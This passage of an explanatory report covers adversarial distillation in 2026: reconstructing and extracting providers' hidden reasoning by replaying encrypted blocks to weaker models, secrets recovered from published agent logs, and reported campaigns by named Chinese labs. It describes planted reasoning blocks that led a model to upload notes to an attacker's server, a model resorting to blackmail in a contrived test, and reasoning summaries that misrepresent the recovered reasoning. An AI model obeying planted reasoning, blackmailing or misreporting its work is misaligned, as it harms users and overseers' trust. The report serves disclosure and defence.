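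It is less clear how much of this came from GPT-5.4 mini. A copier who trained on R1's reasoning instead, which is free to use, would have done just as well on JEEBench and better on LiveCodeBench. On MATH500, the synthetic reasoning beat R1's by 3.8 points, or 19 problems. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the student, R1's own reasoning gave better results on both MATH500 and JEEBench. Zhang and colleagues point out that R1 is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini, so the copier had little to gain from the commercial model.

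The results with the small surrogate are stronger evidence that the student gained ability from the commercial model. Training directly on the small model's reasoning made the student worse. But when the researchers used that reasoning only to train the inversion model, and then applied the inversion model to GPT-5.4 mini's outputs, the student improved on its original JEEBench score. A copier is likely to have only a weaker surrogate whenever the target is well ahead of every open model.

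In a separate comparison, more queries also raised the student's MATH500 score, from 67.0% with 5,000 queries to 77.6% with 10,000 and 80.8% with 15,000. The 10,000-query result differs from the 76.0% in the table, so differences of a point or two probably mean little. The student still scored far below GPT-5.4 mini, which scores 91.4% on MATH500 and 85.1% on JEEBench.

The synthetic reasoning need not match the teacher's actual reasoning. The researchers could compare the two only for R1, whose reasoning is public. With the small model as surrogate, the reconstructions were about 81% as long as R1's reasoning and shared only part of its wording, yet they improved Qwen's JEEBench score. When R1 was the surrogate, students sometimes learned more from the synthetic reasoning than from R1's own. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the dead ends and second thoughts in R1's reasoning, which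 the inversion model leaves out because it is given the answer in advance.

### What the exact reasoning adds

Outsiders can also steal genuine reasoning, as the next section describes, but a provider can study its value using its own models. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, reports an internal study of how cyber capabilities pass from teacher to student. Every training run started from the same pretrained model. One student learned from the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions that users normally see, while the other had access to the teacher's exact reasoning. The training tasks covered coding and defensive cybersecurity.

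After fine-tuning, the student with the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI then trained both students further with reinforcement learning, and that the advantage persisted at higher inference budgets, when the students could use more computation to answer. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports more precisely that the student with the exact reasoning stayed ahead only at the largest budget tested, and that the other student did better at smaller ones.

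OpenAI takes the results to suggest that protecting a model's reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack capabilities. That seems right for a copier who only fine-tunes. The evidence is weaker for a copier who can also use reinforcement learning, and it rests on the results at the largest budget. Those results may still matter most, since a serious attacker would presumably let the model work for a long time on a difficult target. One possible explanation for the shrinking advantage is that reinforcement learning lets a student trained without the teacher's reasoning discover through practice what the other student learned from it. OpenAI has a commercial interest in keeping its models' reasoning hidden, and the mixed result is more believable because it doesn't wholly serve that interest.

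Some developers doubt that distillation helps in the long run. Zhu Wenjia, who works on post-training at ByteDance, discussed this in a talk on 3 December 2026, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 published as *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏”* (2026). Zhu said that a few trillion tokens of good distilled data quickly make a model much more capable, but that the lab can then no longer tell how good its own pretraining was. Zhu also expects distilled data to lose value as models' reasoning becomes harder to read. ByteDance has publicly decided against distillation, so Zhu was also defending company policy, but still conceded that the method works.

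### Whether safeguards carry over

Developers train a deployed model to refuse dangerous requests, and providers add classifiers that check prompts and replies and watch for suspicious accounts. The refusal training is in the model's weights, but the other safeguards are in software that stays with the provider. A student model cannot acquire that software by training on replies, so whoever runs the student decides whether to build a replacement.

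The student could learn the teacher's refusals along with the rest of its behaviour. But a copier who asks about mathematics and programming will see few refusals, and has good reason to filter those out. The student may also gain skills beyond those the copier asked about. OpenAI argues that training on many harmless coding and defensive security outputs may teach a student things that also apply to attacks.

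The Frontier Model Forum states that distilled models keep strong coding abilities but learn "little, if any" of the source model's safety training. It offers no data for this claim.

The closest evidence concerns political censorship. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained American models on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model. They tested for censorship with 76 pairs of questions, each made up of one question on a topic sensitive in China and a matched control. DeepSeek scored 45 points higher for censorship on the sensitive questions than on the controls. The trained models got better at financial reasoning, but their censorship stayed at the level of the original American model.

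This shows that a student can learn from a teacher's outputs without learning to avoid the same subjects. Two things limit how far the result extends to safeguards. First, refusal to help with a cyberattack may be more deeply trained into a model than political censorship. Second, a student trained on its own outputs scored the same as one taught by the Chinese model, so the teacher may have contributed little ability in this experiment. That makes it less surprising that the teacher contributed no censorship.

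Other research shows that it can be hard to keep a teacher model's habits out of a student model. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind team's work on a version of Gemini that had gone through supervised fine-tuning only. The model had unwanted traits, including confusion about the date and a tendency to resort to blackmail in a highly contrived test. The team traced both largely to the teacher model that had written the training examples. Filtering the data often worked poorly. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with a different teacher's removed the traits, but deleting the prompts did not.

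The team does not yet know which features of the data pass on such behaviour. One of its seven hypotheses is subliminal learning, in which a student picks up its teacher's traits from apparently unrelated text if both started from the same weights. Subliminal learning would rarely apply to someone copying a competitor's model, but the other hypotheses might. Some of the teacher's caution could therefore survive in the student even after the copier has removed every refusal from the data. The copier could still train that caution away, and the copy would lack the provider's classifiers and account monitoring in any case.

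## Recovering reasoning that the provider hides

The inversion model that Zhang and colleagues trained produced only guesses at a commercial model's reasoning. A few months later, other researchers recovered what appears to be the genuine reasoning text from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. All three companies were sending the hidden reasoning to customers in encrypted blocks, and their servers would usually decrypt a block regardless of which customer or conversation it came from, so the researchers did not have to break into a server or crack the encryption.

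### Why customers hold reasoning they cannot read

Providers hide reasoning mainly to keep it from anyone trying to copy their models. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic considers reasoning the most valuable kind of data for copiers. The reasoning can also contain dangerous information that the answer leaves out. Panfilov and colleagues explain that developers train models to keep such information out of their answers but hesitate to train the reasoning the same way, because this could make it a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

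A model often needs its earlier reasoning again. If it calls a tool, such as the customer's own database, partway through a problem, the provider stops work until the customer's software sends the tool's result in a new request. To continue from there, the model needs the reasoning that led it to call the tool.

Many API services are stateless, meaning the server keeps nothing between requests and the customer's software sends the whole conversation each time. Some customers also choose a mode in which the provider retains none of their data. Instead of storing the reasoning, the provider therefore encrypts it and adds it to the reply as a block of unreadable characters. Anthropic tells customers to pass this block back unchanged, and the server then decrypts it for the model. According to the Amazon Web Services page *Thinking encryption*, customers are required to return the blocks only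 when the model is using tools.

### What authenticated encryption guarantees

The blocks appear to use authenticated encryption, a standard technique that prevents anyone without the secret key from reading a message or altering it undetected. The server detects changes using a tag, a short string it computes from the key and the encrypted message. When a block comes back, the server checks the tag and rejects the block if anything has changed. The tag can also cover associated data, which is unencrypted information sent with the message, such as the name of the model that wrote it.

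A valid tag proves only that somebody with the key made the block. It doesn't show that the block belongs to this customer or conversation unless the provider includes those details when computing the tag and later checks them. An exact copy of a valid block is also valid, and sending one again is called a replay. Encryption also doesn't protect the reasoning once the server has decrypted it, because the model has to process the text to use it and may then repeat it.

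Encryption also leaves the length of a message visible. Green (2026), in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, showed that this can reveal a secret in an application's instructions. Green had the model do a long calculation if one bit of the secret was 1 and a short one if it was 0, and give the same visible answer either way. The size of the encrypted block, or the response time, then revealed the bit. Better encryption would not fix this, because the leak comes from how long the model reasons.

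### From replay to extraction

Green's main finding, published in May 2026, was that an old block could be replayed without an error, even in a different account, as long as it was unaltered. OpenAI's service also accepted one model's blocks with another model. Green concluded that each provider was probably using a single key for all its customers. In one demonstration, a model reasoned about a social security number in one account. When Green replayed the block in a second account, the model there produced the number without being asked for it.

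Green could not turn this into a reliable way to steal secrets. If the original instructions told the model to keep something private, it usually did, even after a replay. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the report. Anthropic said it saw no security implications but might warn application developers. Green still advised both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts before someone found a way to exploit them.

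By early July, Panfilov and colleagues had found a way to recover hidden reasoning. Providers train their strongest models extensively not to reveal their reasoning, but often train their cheaper models less. The researchers took a block of hidden reasoning from a strong model, gave it to a weaker model from the same provider, and got the weaker model to write out the reasoning as if it were its own. The strong model never received a suspicious request, so a provider that watched only for attacks on its best model would have missed this one.

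The flaw was broader at some providers than at others. At Google, every model tested could read every other model's blocks. The same was true at Anthropic, except that no other model could read Claude Fable 5's blocks. At OpenAI, older models could not read blocks from the newest series, but the smallest model in that series could. Recovering reasoning through that model took repeated attempts and was harder than with Anthropic's smallest model.

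### How accurate the recovered text is

To check the recovered text, Panfilov and colleagues gave the models 120 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. For each problem, they compared the provider's reported count of reasoning tokens with the count in the recovered text. The counts were close for most problems on all the models tested.

Matching counts make it unlikely that the weaker model was summarizing, but they don't rule out copying errors. The researchers had no authentic copy of the reasoning to compare with theirs. The weaker model also generates words with some randomness, so it could have changed or invented passages without changing the length much.

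The researchers estimate that decoding 10,000 traces would cost about $720, assuming 12,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens per trace. This covers only the calls to the weaker model. The attacker must also pay for the stronger model to produce the reasoning, unless the blocks come from somebody else's published logs.

### Secrets in published logs

Developers often publish logs of AI agents' work so that others can reproduce it. They may first delete passwords and names from the readable text, but they can't remove them from the blocks of hidden reasoning, which they can't read. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. They decoded 315,320 blocks and used a language model to search them for private information, finding 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys, and 367 items of personal data.

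Some of the personal data was fictional, because some logs came from benchmark tests in which the agent had an invented person's details. Real user sessions alone yielded 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens, 7 private keys and 30 personal email addresses. Leaks appeared in 0.3% of all the blocks, but 4.9% of the sessions had at least one because a session contains many blocks.

Asking the agent to clean up a session could make the problem worse, because the model would reread the history and repeat, in its hidden reasoning, the secrets it had to remove. The published log then contained an encrypted copy of the secrets its owner had deleted.

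Of the 704 sensitive items that the researchers recovered from the genuine sessions, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. The other 640 did appear there, which is evidence that the recovered text is accurate. In the basic attack, the weaker model receives the encrypted block without the surrounding conversation, so it could hardly have produced so many matching details unless it was reading the original reasoning.

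An attacker could also publish a session log containing a block of hidden reasoning in which a model has already accepted a malicious instruction. Anyone who resumes the session passes that reasoning to their own model as if that model had produced it. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 continued a research task from such a log, whose readable text showed no sign of the attack, and uploaded its notes to the attacker's server after every change.

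### Two remedies and what they cost

A provider can keep the reasoning on its own servers and give the customer only a random identifier. An outsider then has no encrypted text to collect, although the server must still check that the identifier comes from the right account and conversation. Panfilov and colleagues expect this approach to raise storage costs and make the API much more complicated. Storing the reasoning is also hard to reconcile with a promise to retain no customer data.

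The alternative is contextual binding, which ties each block to its user, its model and the conversation that produced it. The provider can bind a block to its user simply by putting an account identifier in the associated data and rejecting the block if another account sends it. A server can also refuse blocks from any model other than the one the customer is now using, but customers then lose the reasoning when they switch models.

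For the conversation, Panfilov and colleagues propose a chain in which each block carries a fingerprint of the one before it:

fingerprint = H(user ID ‖ session ID ‖ H(r ‖ s₂) ‖ s₁)

Here r is the reasoning in the previous block, s₁ and s₂ are extra values called salts, and ‖ joins items end to end. H is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string that changes if the data changes. The server recomputes the fingerprint when a block comes back. If an attacker has moved the block into a new conversation, the previous block is missing and the check fails.

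But honest customers also edit conversations, for example by branching from an earlier point or deleting old messages to save space. If each block were bound to every word before it, these edits would invalidate the reasoning. The researchers therefore suggest a looser rule that only requires the remaining blocks to be in their original order. An attacker could still replay an entire conversation in order and ask a compatible model to transcribe it, but a single captured block would no longer be enough, which makes the attack more expensive.

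Neither remedy protects blocks that people have already published. To protect those, the provider has to retire the old keys and refuse anything encrypted with them, which also prevents customers from resuming old sessions. Panfilov and colleagues suggest a transition period during which customers can prove a session is theirs and have its blocks reissued.

Even with perfect binding, the right model in the right conversation can still repeat its own reasoning. *EchoCoT* (2026) points out that reasoning from the current turn can stay in the model's context across several tool calls, and an attacker may still try to extract it from there. Either remedy therefore also requires training models to refuse such requests.

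### What the providers changed

Panfilov and colleagues told the providers about the flaw before publishing their paper in August. All the providers acknowledged the report, and the researchers could then no longer carry out the same attacks. By that time, operators of a copying campaign had already tried replay against OpenAI's models. OpenAI stressed in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, that the operators had not broken its encryption. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI called the method novel. Getting a model to transcribe the reasoning at scale may have been new, but Green had told OpenAI months earlier about replays between accounts.

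OpenAI closed the route that let someone holding another user's block recover its contents. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* adds that the company strengthened the separation between users, organisations and model families, and began checking replies for leaked reasoning as it sent them. OpenAI had not yet extended the same protection to all the models that partners host, and still needed further checks on tool outputs.

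Anthropic also restricted where blocks work. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, Anthropic's older models can no longer read newer models' reasoning, and only the organisation that made the request can use a block from Claude Sonnet 5.5. With two other recent models, API accounts created since 31 August cannot edit certain parts of the earlier conversation. Some customers had to adapt their software.

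Anthropic said on 12 October that copiers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The drop is the company's own measurement and reflects classifiers and account bans as well as the limits on blocks. *RECAST* (2026) reports a consistent result from an outside test, in which three extraction methods, including replay, recovered no reasoning from Claude Sonnet 5.5. The test covered one model and known methods, so it is weak evidence about an attacker who keeps trying new methods.

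OpenAI went further with GPT-6.2, released on 17 November. OKDIARIO reports that the system now ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards that reasoning if someone rewrites an earlier message. Older models with weaker protection can no longer read the reasoning.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards itself, using automated attacks from six AI models. The attacks adapted to the system's responses. The table shows their average success rate.

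| Reasoning under attack | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Adaptive attackers make this a harder test than a fixed list of known attacks, though outsiders may think of approaches that OpenAI's attacking models missed. Binding could explain much of the first drop, but it can't easily explain the second, because the model must have its current reasoning available while it works. Refusal training and classifiers probably matter more for the second drop, but OpenAI changed the model and several safeguards together, so the results don't separate their effects.

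A patient attacker could still exploit the remaining 0.9% success rate. The s1 student described in the previous section learned from only 1,000 examples. If each success yielded one complete trace, collecting 1,000 traces would take about 110,000 attempts at the new rate, compared with about 4,400 at the old one. The attack would cost far more, and the provider would have many more chances to notice it.

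### The cost to customers

O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them to supervise autonomous agents. The first sign that an agent is going wrong often appears in its reasoning, and customers who cannot see it may notice the problem only after the agent has done damage.

Panfilov and colleagues found that a considerable number of the summaries shown in place of the full reasoning misrepresented the reasoning they recovered. On one competition problem, the summary described Claude Opus 4.8 working methodically through the geometry, but the recovered text began with the model recognising the problem and stating the answer. The researchers suggest that providers consider showing the full reasoning of older models, whose secrets are worth less to competitors.

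## The distillation campaigns reported in 2026 and the evidence for them

In 2026, American AI companies, and later the US government, accused Chinese developers by name of adversarial distillation, in some cases involving millions of requests. The accusers hold most of the evidence and have published only part of it.

### How a campaign gets access

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese lab that wants Claude's answers generally goes through a reseller. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, these resellers, or "transfer stations", open thousands of accounts using false identities, fake or stolen payment cards and stolen API keys, then pass their customers' requests through those accounts.

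Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

In September, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It lists several other routes to US models, including cloud platforms and aggregators that hide who sent a request. Labs also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. If a provider blocks one route, software switches to another. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that central systems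 choose a route for each request based on which services are available and how much of each quota remains.

Anthropic saw this switching when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, which quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. The banned accounts had used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards.

Some labs test extraction techniques before they start collecting a model's outputs. One lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract its reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, and the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

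A lab can also get a model's answers without querying it. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations with Claude. It also says MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, none of MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to collect training data.

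### What the companies and agencies reported

In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, mostly aimed at programming and tool use. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

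DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, at over 150,000 exchanges. It used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and to write inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted the rewritten questions for training its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

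By September, Anthropic had found further campaigns by seven Chinese labs. It gave counts for five of them, totaling about 190 million exchanges, and attributed four-fifths of these to Alibaba. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models.

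OpenAI's September report covers a narrower activity, attempts to extract hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports that these began at a low volume on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that followed an extraction pattern. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI later found over 15,000 users sending similar prompts. It had stopped the campaign by 28 July. OpenAI believes that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign but doesn't know whether all the users belonged to one group. It didn't disclose how often the attempts succeeded.

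Google has reported a much smaller campaign that sent Gemini over 100,000 requests, according to an NBC News report cited in The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Google attributed such attempts to companies and researchers seeking a competitive advantage.

The three agencies made the broadest accusations. They say six Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

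| Company | Anthropic, February | Anthropic, September | NSA, CISA and FBI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Over 23 million, May to July | Active since at least mid-2025 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Active since at least late 2024 |
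| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | Distilled billions of tokens by mid-2026 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | Not named |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | Distilled several models in late 2025 |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count | Not named |
| StepFun | Not named | Not named | Active from late 2025 to early 2026 |

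Anthropic's September counts cover different periods, so they don't reliably show which lab was most active. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day over two weeks, more than three times Moonshot's daily average over three months.

Not every exchange represents a new training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. The counts therefore probably overstate how much new material the labs gained, though a lab may not need much. The s1 student model learned from 1,000 examples, and Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

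### Customers' requests sent on to Claude

Anthropic claims that when some customers asked for Moonshot's Kimi model, Moonshot sent them Claude's replies and passed them off as Kimi's. In one ten-day period, it forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. According to Anthropic, Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and used replay, the technique described in the previous section, to recover Claude's reasoning.

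This helps someone copying a model because the requests come from people doing real work, so their content looks like ordinary use.

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek did something similar but picked out users of particular programming tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code. Xiaomi saved its customers' conversations and later ran them through Claude. Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi's customers received Claude's replies.

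The labs also sent their customers' data to Anthropic. One Moonshot user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance data on one person, including video from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Requests relayed by DeepSeek exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers that it was sharing their data, and believes DeepSeek's customers were probably unaware. Apart from the question of whether distillation itself is wrong, Anthropic considers the labs' handling of user data likely to violate privacy laws and their own terms of service.

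### How well the evidence identifies the culprits

Anthropic attributed the campaigns to particular labs with "high confidence". In February, it cited matching IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, observations by other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers through metadata and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's published product plans.

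DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, which suggests a common operator but doesn't identify it. Metadata that leads to named employees is much stronger evidence, provided it is genuine. Resellers make attribution harder. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so identifying an account isn't enough to identify the lab behind each request.

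Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic has published counts, descriptions of techniques and a few sample prompts, but not the IP addresses, metadata or request logs behind its conclusions. In the same September report, it listed domains and an IP address used by a network of deceptive dating apps, but gave no such list for the distillation campaigns. Anthropic may have good reasons to withhold the evidence, since publishing it could expose innocent customers or help labs avoid detection, but readers have to trust a company that competes with the labs it accuses.

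The strongest evidence against Moonshot is that Anthropic and OpenAI each reported attempts to extract reasoning from their own services, including by replay, and each linked the attempts to Moonshot. Their findings aren't fully independent, because AI companies share information about these campaigns. The agencies may also have relied partly on the companies' evidence.

In July, Moonshot denied creating Kimi K3 through distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was too soon to judge whether Moonshot had copied his company's models. Moonshot's denial came before the detailed accusations in September and doesn't address the relaying of customers' requests. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US accusations on 9 September, saying they had no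 factual or legal basis and calling distillation a neutral, widely used technique.

There is good evidence that somebody collected answers from American models on a large scale, and fairly good evidence that Moonshot and several other labs were responsible. It is much harder to show that the answers were used to train a particular model. Business Today suggests that the campaign against OpenAI may have helped Moonshot train Kimi K3, but Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, eight days before the main burst of requests. Only the low-volume activity of early July could have contributed, and Moonshot had little time to use those answers before the release.

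### Dates that don't fit

The agencies' advisory has a more serious problem with dates. It lists 12 models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. At least eight of the 12 came out later, including these six:

| Model on the agencies' list | Release date |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 |
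| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 |

The agencies may have meant later versions as well. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, and released V3.2 in December. That would explain some of the entries, but Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 all came out after mid-2025, so either the list or the period must be wrong.

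The agencies' claim about MiniMax has a similar problem. They say that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve its M2 model, but it released M2 on 27 October 2025, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. MiniMax released an updated version, M2.1, in December, so the agencies may again have used one name for several versions.

These errors don't show that DeepSeek or MiniMax is innocent, and OpenAI had accused DeepSeek long before the advisory. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that OpenAI and Microsoft were already banning accounts suspected of distillation in early 2025, and that DeepSeek was among the companies OpenAI investigated. OpenAI later told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

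But the errors do weaken the agencies' argument about DeepSeek's costs. The agencies call its published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of distilled data. That figure comes from the technical report on the original V3, which could have used distilled data from only the oldest models on the list.

The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. Anthropic says only one of the distillation cases in its September report involved Fable, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's, which Zhipu abandoned. It also says the vast majority of the relayed requests in its ten-day Moonshot example went to Opus. The agencies may have information from other sources, but they haven't said what it is.

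### A test on Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so outsiders can look for signs of distillation in the model itself. Panfilov and colleagues did this using the Claude reasoning they had recovered. They began K3's reasoning on a problem with the first 1% of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning on it, a technique called prefilling, and let K3 write the rest of the reasoning and the whole visible answer. They then measured how many sequences of one to three tokens K3's answer shared with the beginning of Opus's answer.

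The test used 30 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. For each problem, the researchers generated batches of up to 100 answers and scored the one closest to Opus's. They repeated the test with Inkling, another open model, for comparison. The table gives the average overlap.

| Model | Problems | Without Opus's reasoning | With 1% of Opus's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
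| Kimi K3 | Science and mathematics | 0.160 | 0.305 |
| Kimi K3 | Other subjects | 0.203 | 0.289 |
| Inkling | Science and mathematics | 0.205 | 0.217 |
| Inkling | Other subjects | 0.239 | 0.241 |

K3's answers became more like Opus's on 29 of the 30 problems, while Inkling's barely changed. One would expect this if K3 had trained on Opus's reasoning and answers together, because a few words of the reasoning could then prompt K3 to continue in the same style.

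Another explanation is that K3 imitates whatever reasoning it receives. To test this, the researchers gave it the start of Inkling's reasoning instead, and found no significant shift towards Inkling's answers. This control is less decisive because K3's overlap with Inkling on the scientific problems was already 0.337 without prefilling, which may have left less room for it to rise.

In further tests, K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 assigned higher probabilities to passages of recovered Claude and GPT text than Inkling or DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. When given a little of Opus's reasoning, K3 and GLM-5.2 also reasoned more like Opus. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no comparable change, but it came out in August 2025, before the July 2026 campaign that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek.

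Panfilov and colleagues say their analysis cannot establish distillation. They tested only a few problems, had imperfect copies of the reasoning and couldn't control how outside services ran the models. Even if K3 learned from Claude's reasoning, the test couldn't show how Moonshot got it. Still, their analysis is the best public evidence about K3 that doesn't come from one of the accusers, and it makes Moonshot's denial harder to accept.

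### Breach of contract or theft

Google calls distillation attacks intellectual property theft. One can reasonably argue that someone who copies a model this way breaks a contract but steals nothing, because the provider sells its answers and still has its model afterwards. OpenAI's terms even give customers ownership of the output, though they forbid using it to develop competing models.

US intellectual property law doesn't clearly fill the gap. Copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, so text written entirely by a model generally has no copyright. Trade secret law protects information only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and answers sold to the public are hard to call secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act also expressly permits reverse engineering, and a distiller can argue that training on a product's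 output is a form of it.

The argument is strongest for a copier who pays for an account and trains on visible answers, and much weaker for the campaigns Anthropic describes. Using stolen cards and API keys is fraud, whatever the legal status of the answers. Under the Act, misrepresentation is also an improper way to acquire a secret. Hidden reasoning is a more plausible secret than a visible answer because providers encrypt it.

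Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy because they trained their own models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. The Decoder introduces the companies' complaint about data theft with "yes, you read that right". In 2025, a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but its library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion.

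The companies can reply that a language model doesn't replace the books it learned from, whereas a distilled model may compete directly with its teacher. That is a real difference, although many writers would dispute that language models don't replace books. American companies have also distilled each other's models. Engadget reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had trained on OpenAI's output, yet the advisory describes xAI's Grok only as a victim. The charge of hypocrisy weakens the companies' moral case, but it doesn't affect whether the campaigns took place.

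### US policy

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes the accused as breaking into American networks. However, ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* quotes Kratsios as referring to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and to jailbreaking (using prompts to get around a model's restrictions).

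Kratsios conceded that the copies don't reproduce the full abilities of the originals. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he was concerned that they appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost, and that copiers can remove safeguards. Lawfare doubted that the White House's plan would worry Chinese labs.

The agencies went further in their September advisory by naming companies, but their main recommendations are that American AI developers detect suspicious use, alter the answers they give to suspected copiers and share information with each other.

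Distillation also affects the debate over US limits on exports of advanced chips to China. Anthropic, which supports the limits, argues that distillation lets Chinese labs get around them by copying abilities they would otherwise have to develop. It says that rapid Chinese progress is therefore poor evidence that the limits have failed, and that the limits still help because large-scale distillation also needs advanced chips. It does need them, but fine-tuning an existing model takes far less computing power than training one from scratch, so the limits should hinder distillation less than original development. Anthropic's argument about Chinese progress also depends on how much of that progress came from distillation, and counts of exchanges don't measure that.

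## Detecting and weakening distillation

Once a distiller has collected a model's answers, the provider cannot stop anyone from training on them. Most defences therefore try to keep distillers from collecting answers or to make the answers less useful as training data.

### Telling a distiller from a heavy customer

A single request is rarely enough to identify distillation. Anthropic gives an example prompt, based on ones it has seen, that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete and transparent reasoning. Many businesses could send such a prompt, but it becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

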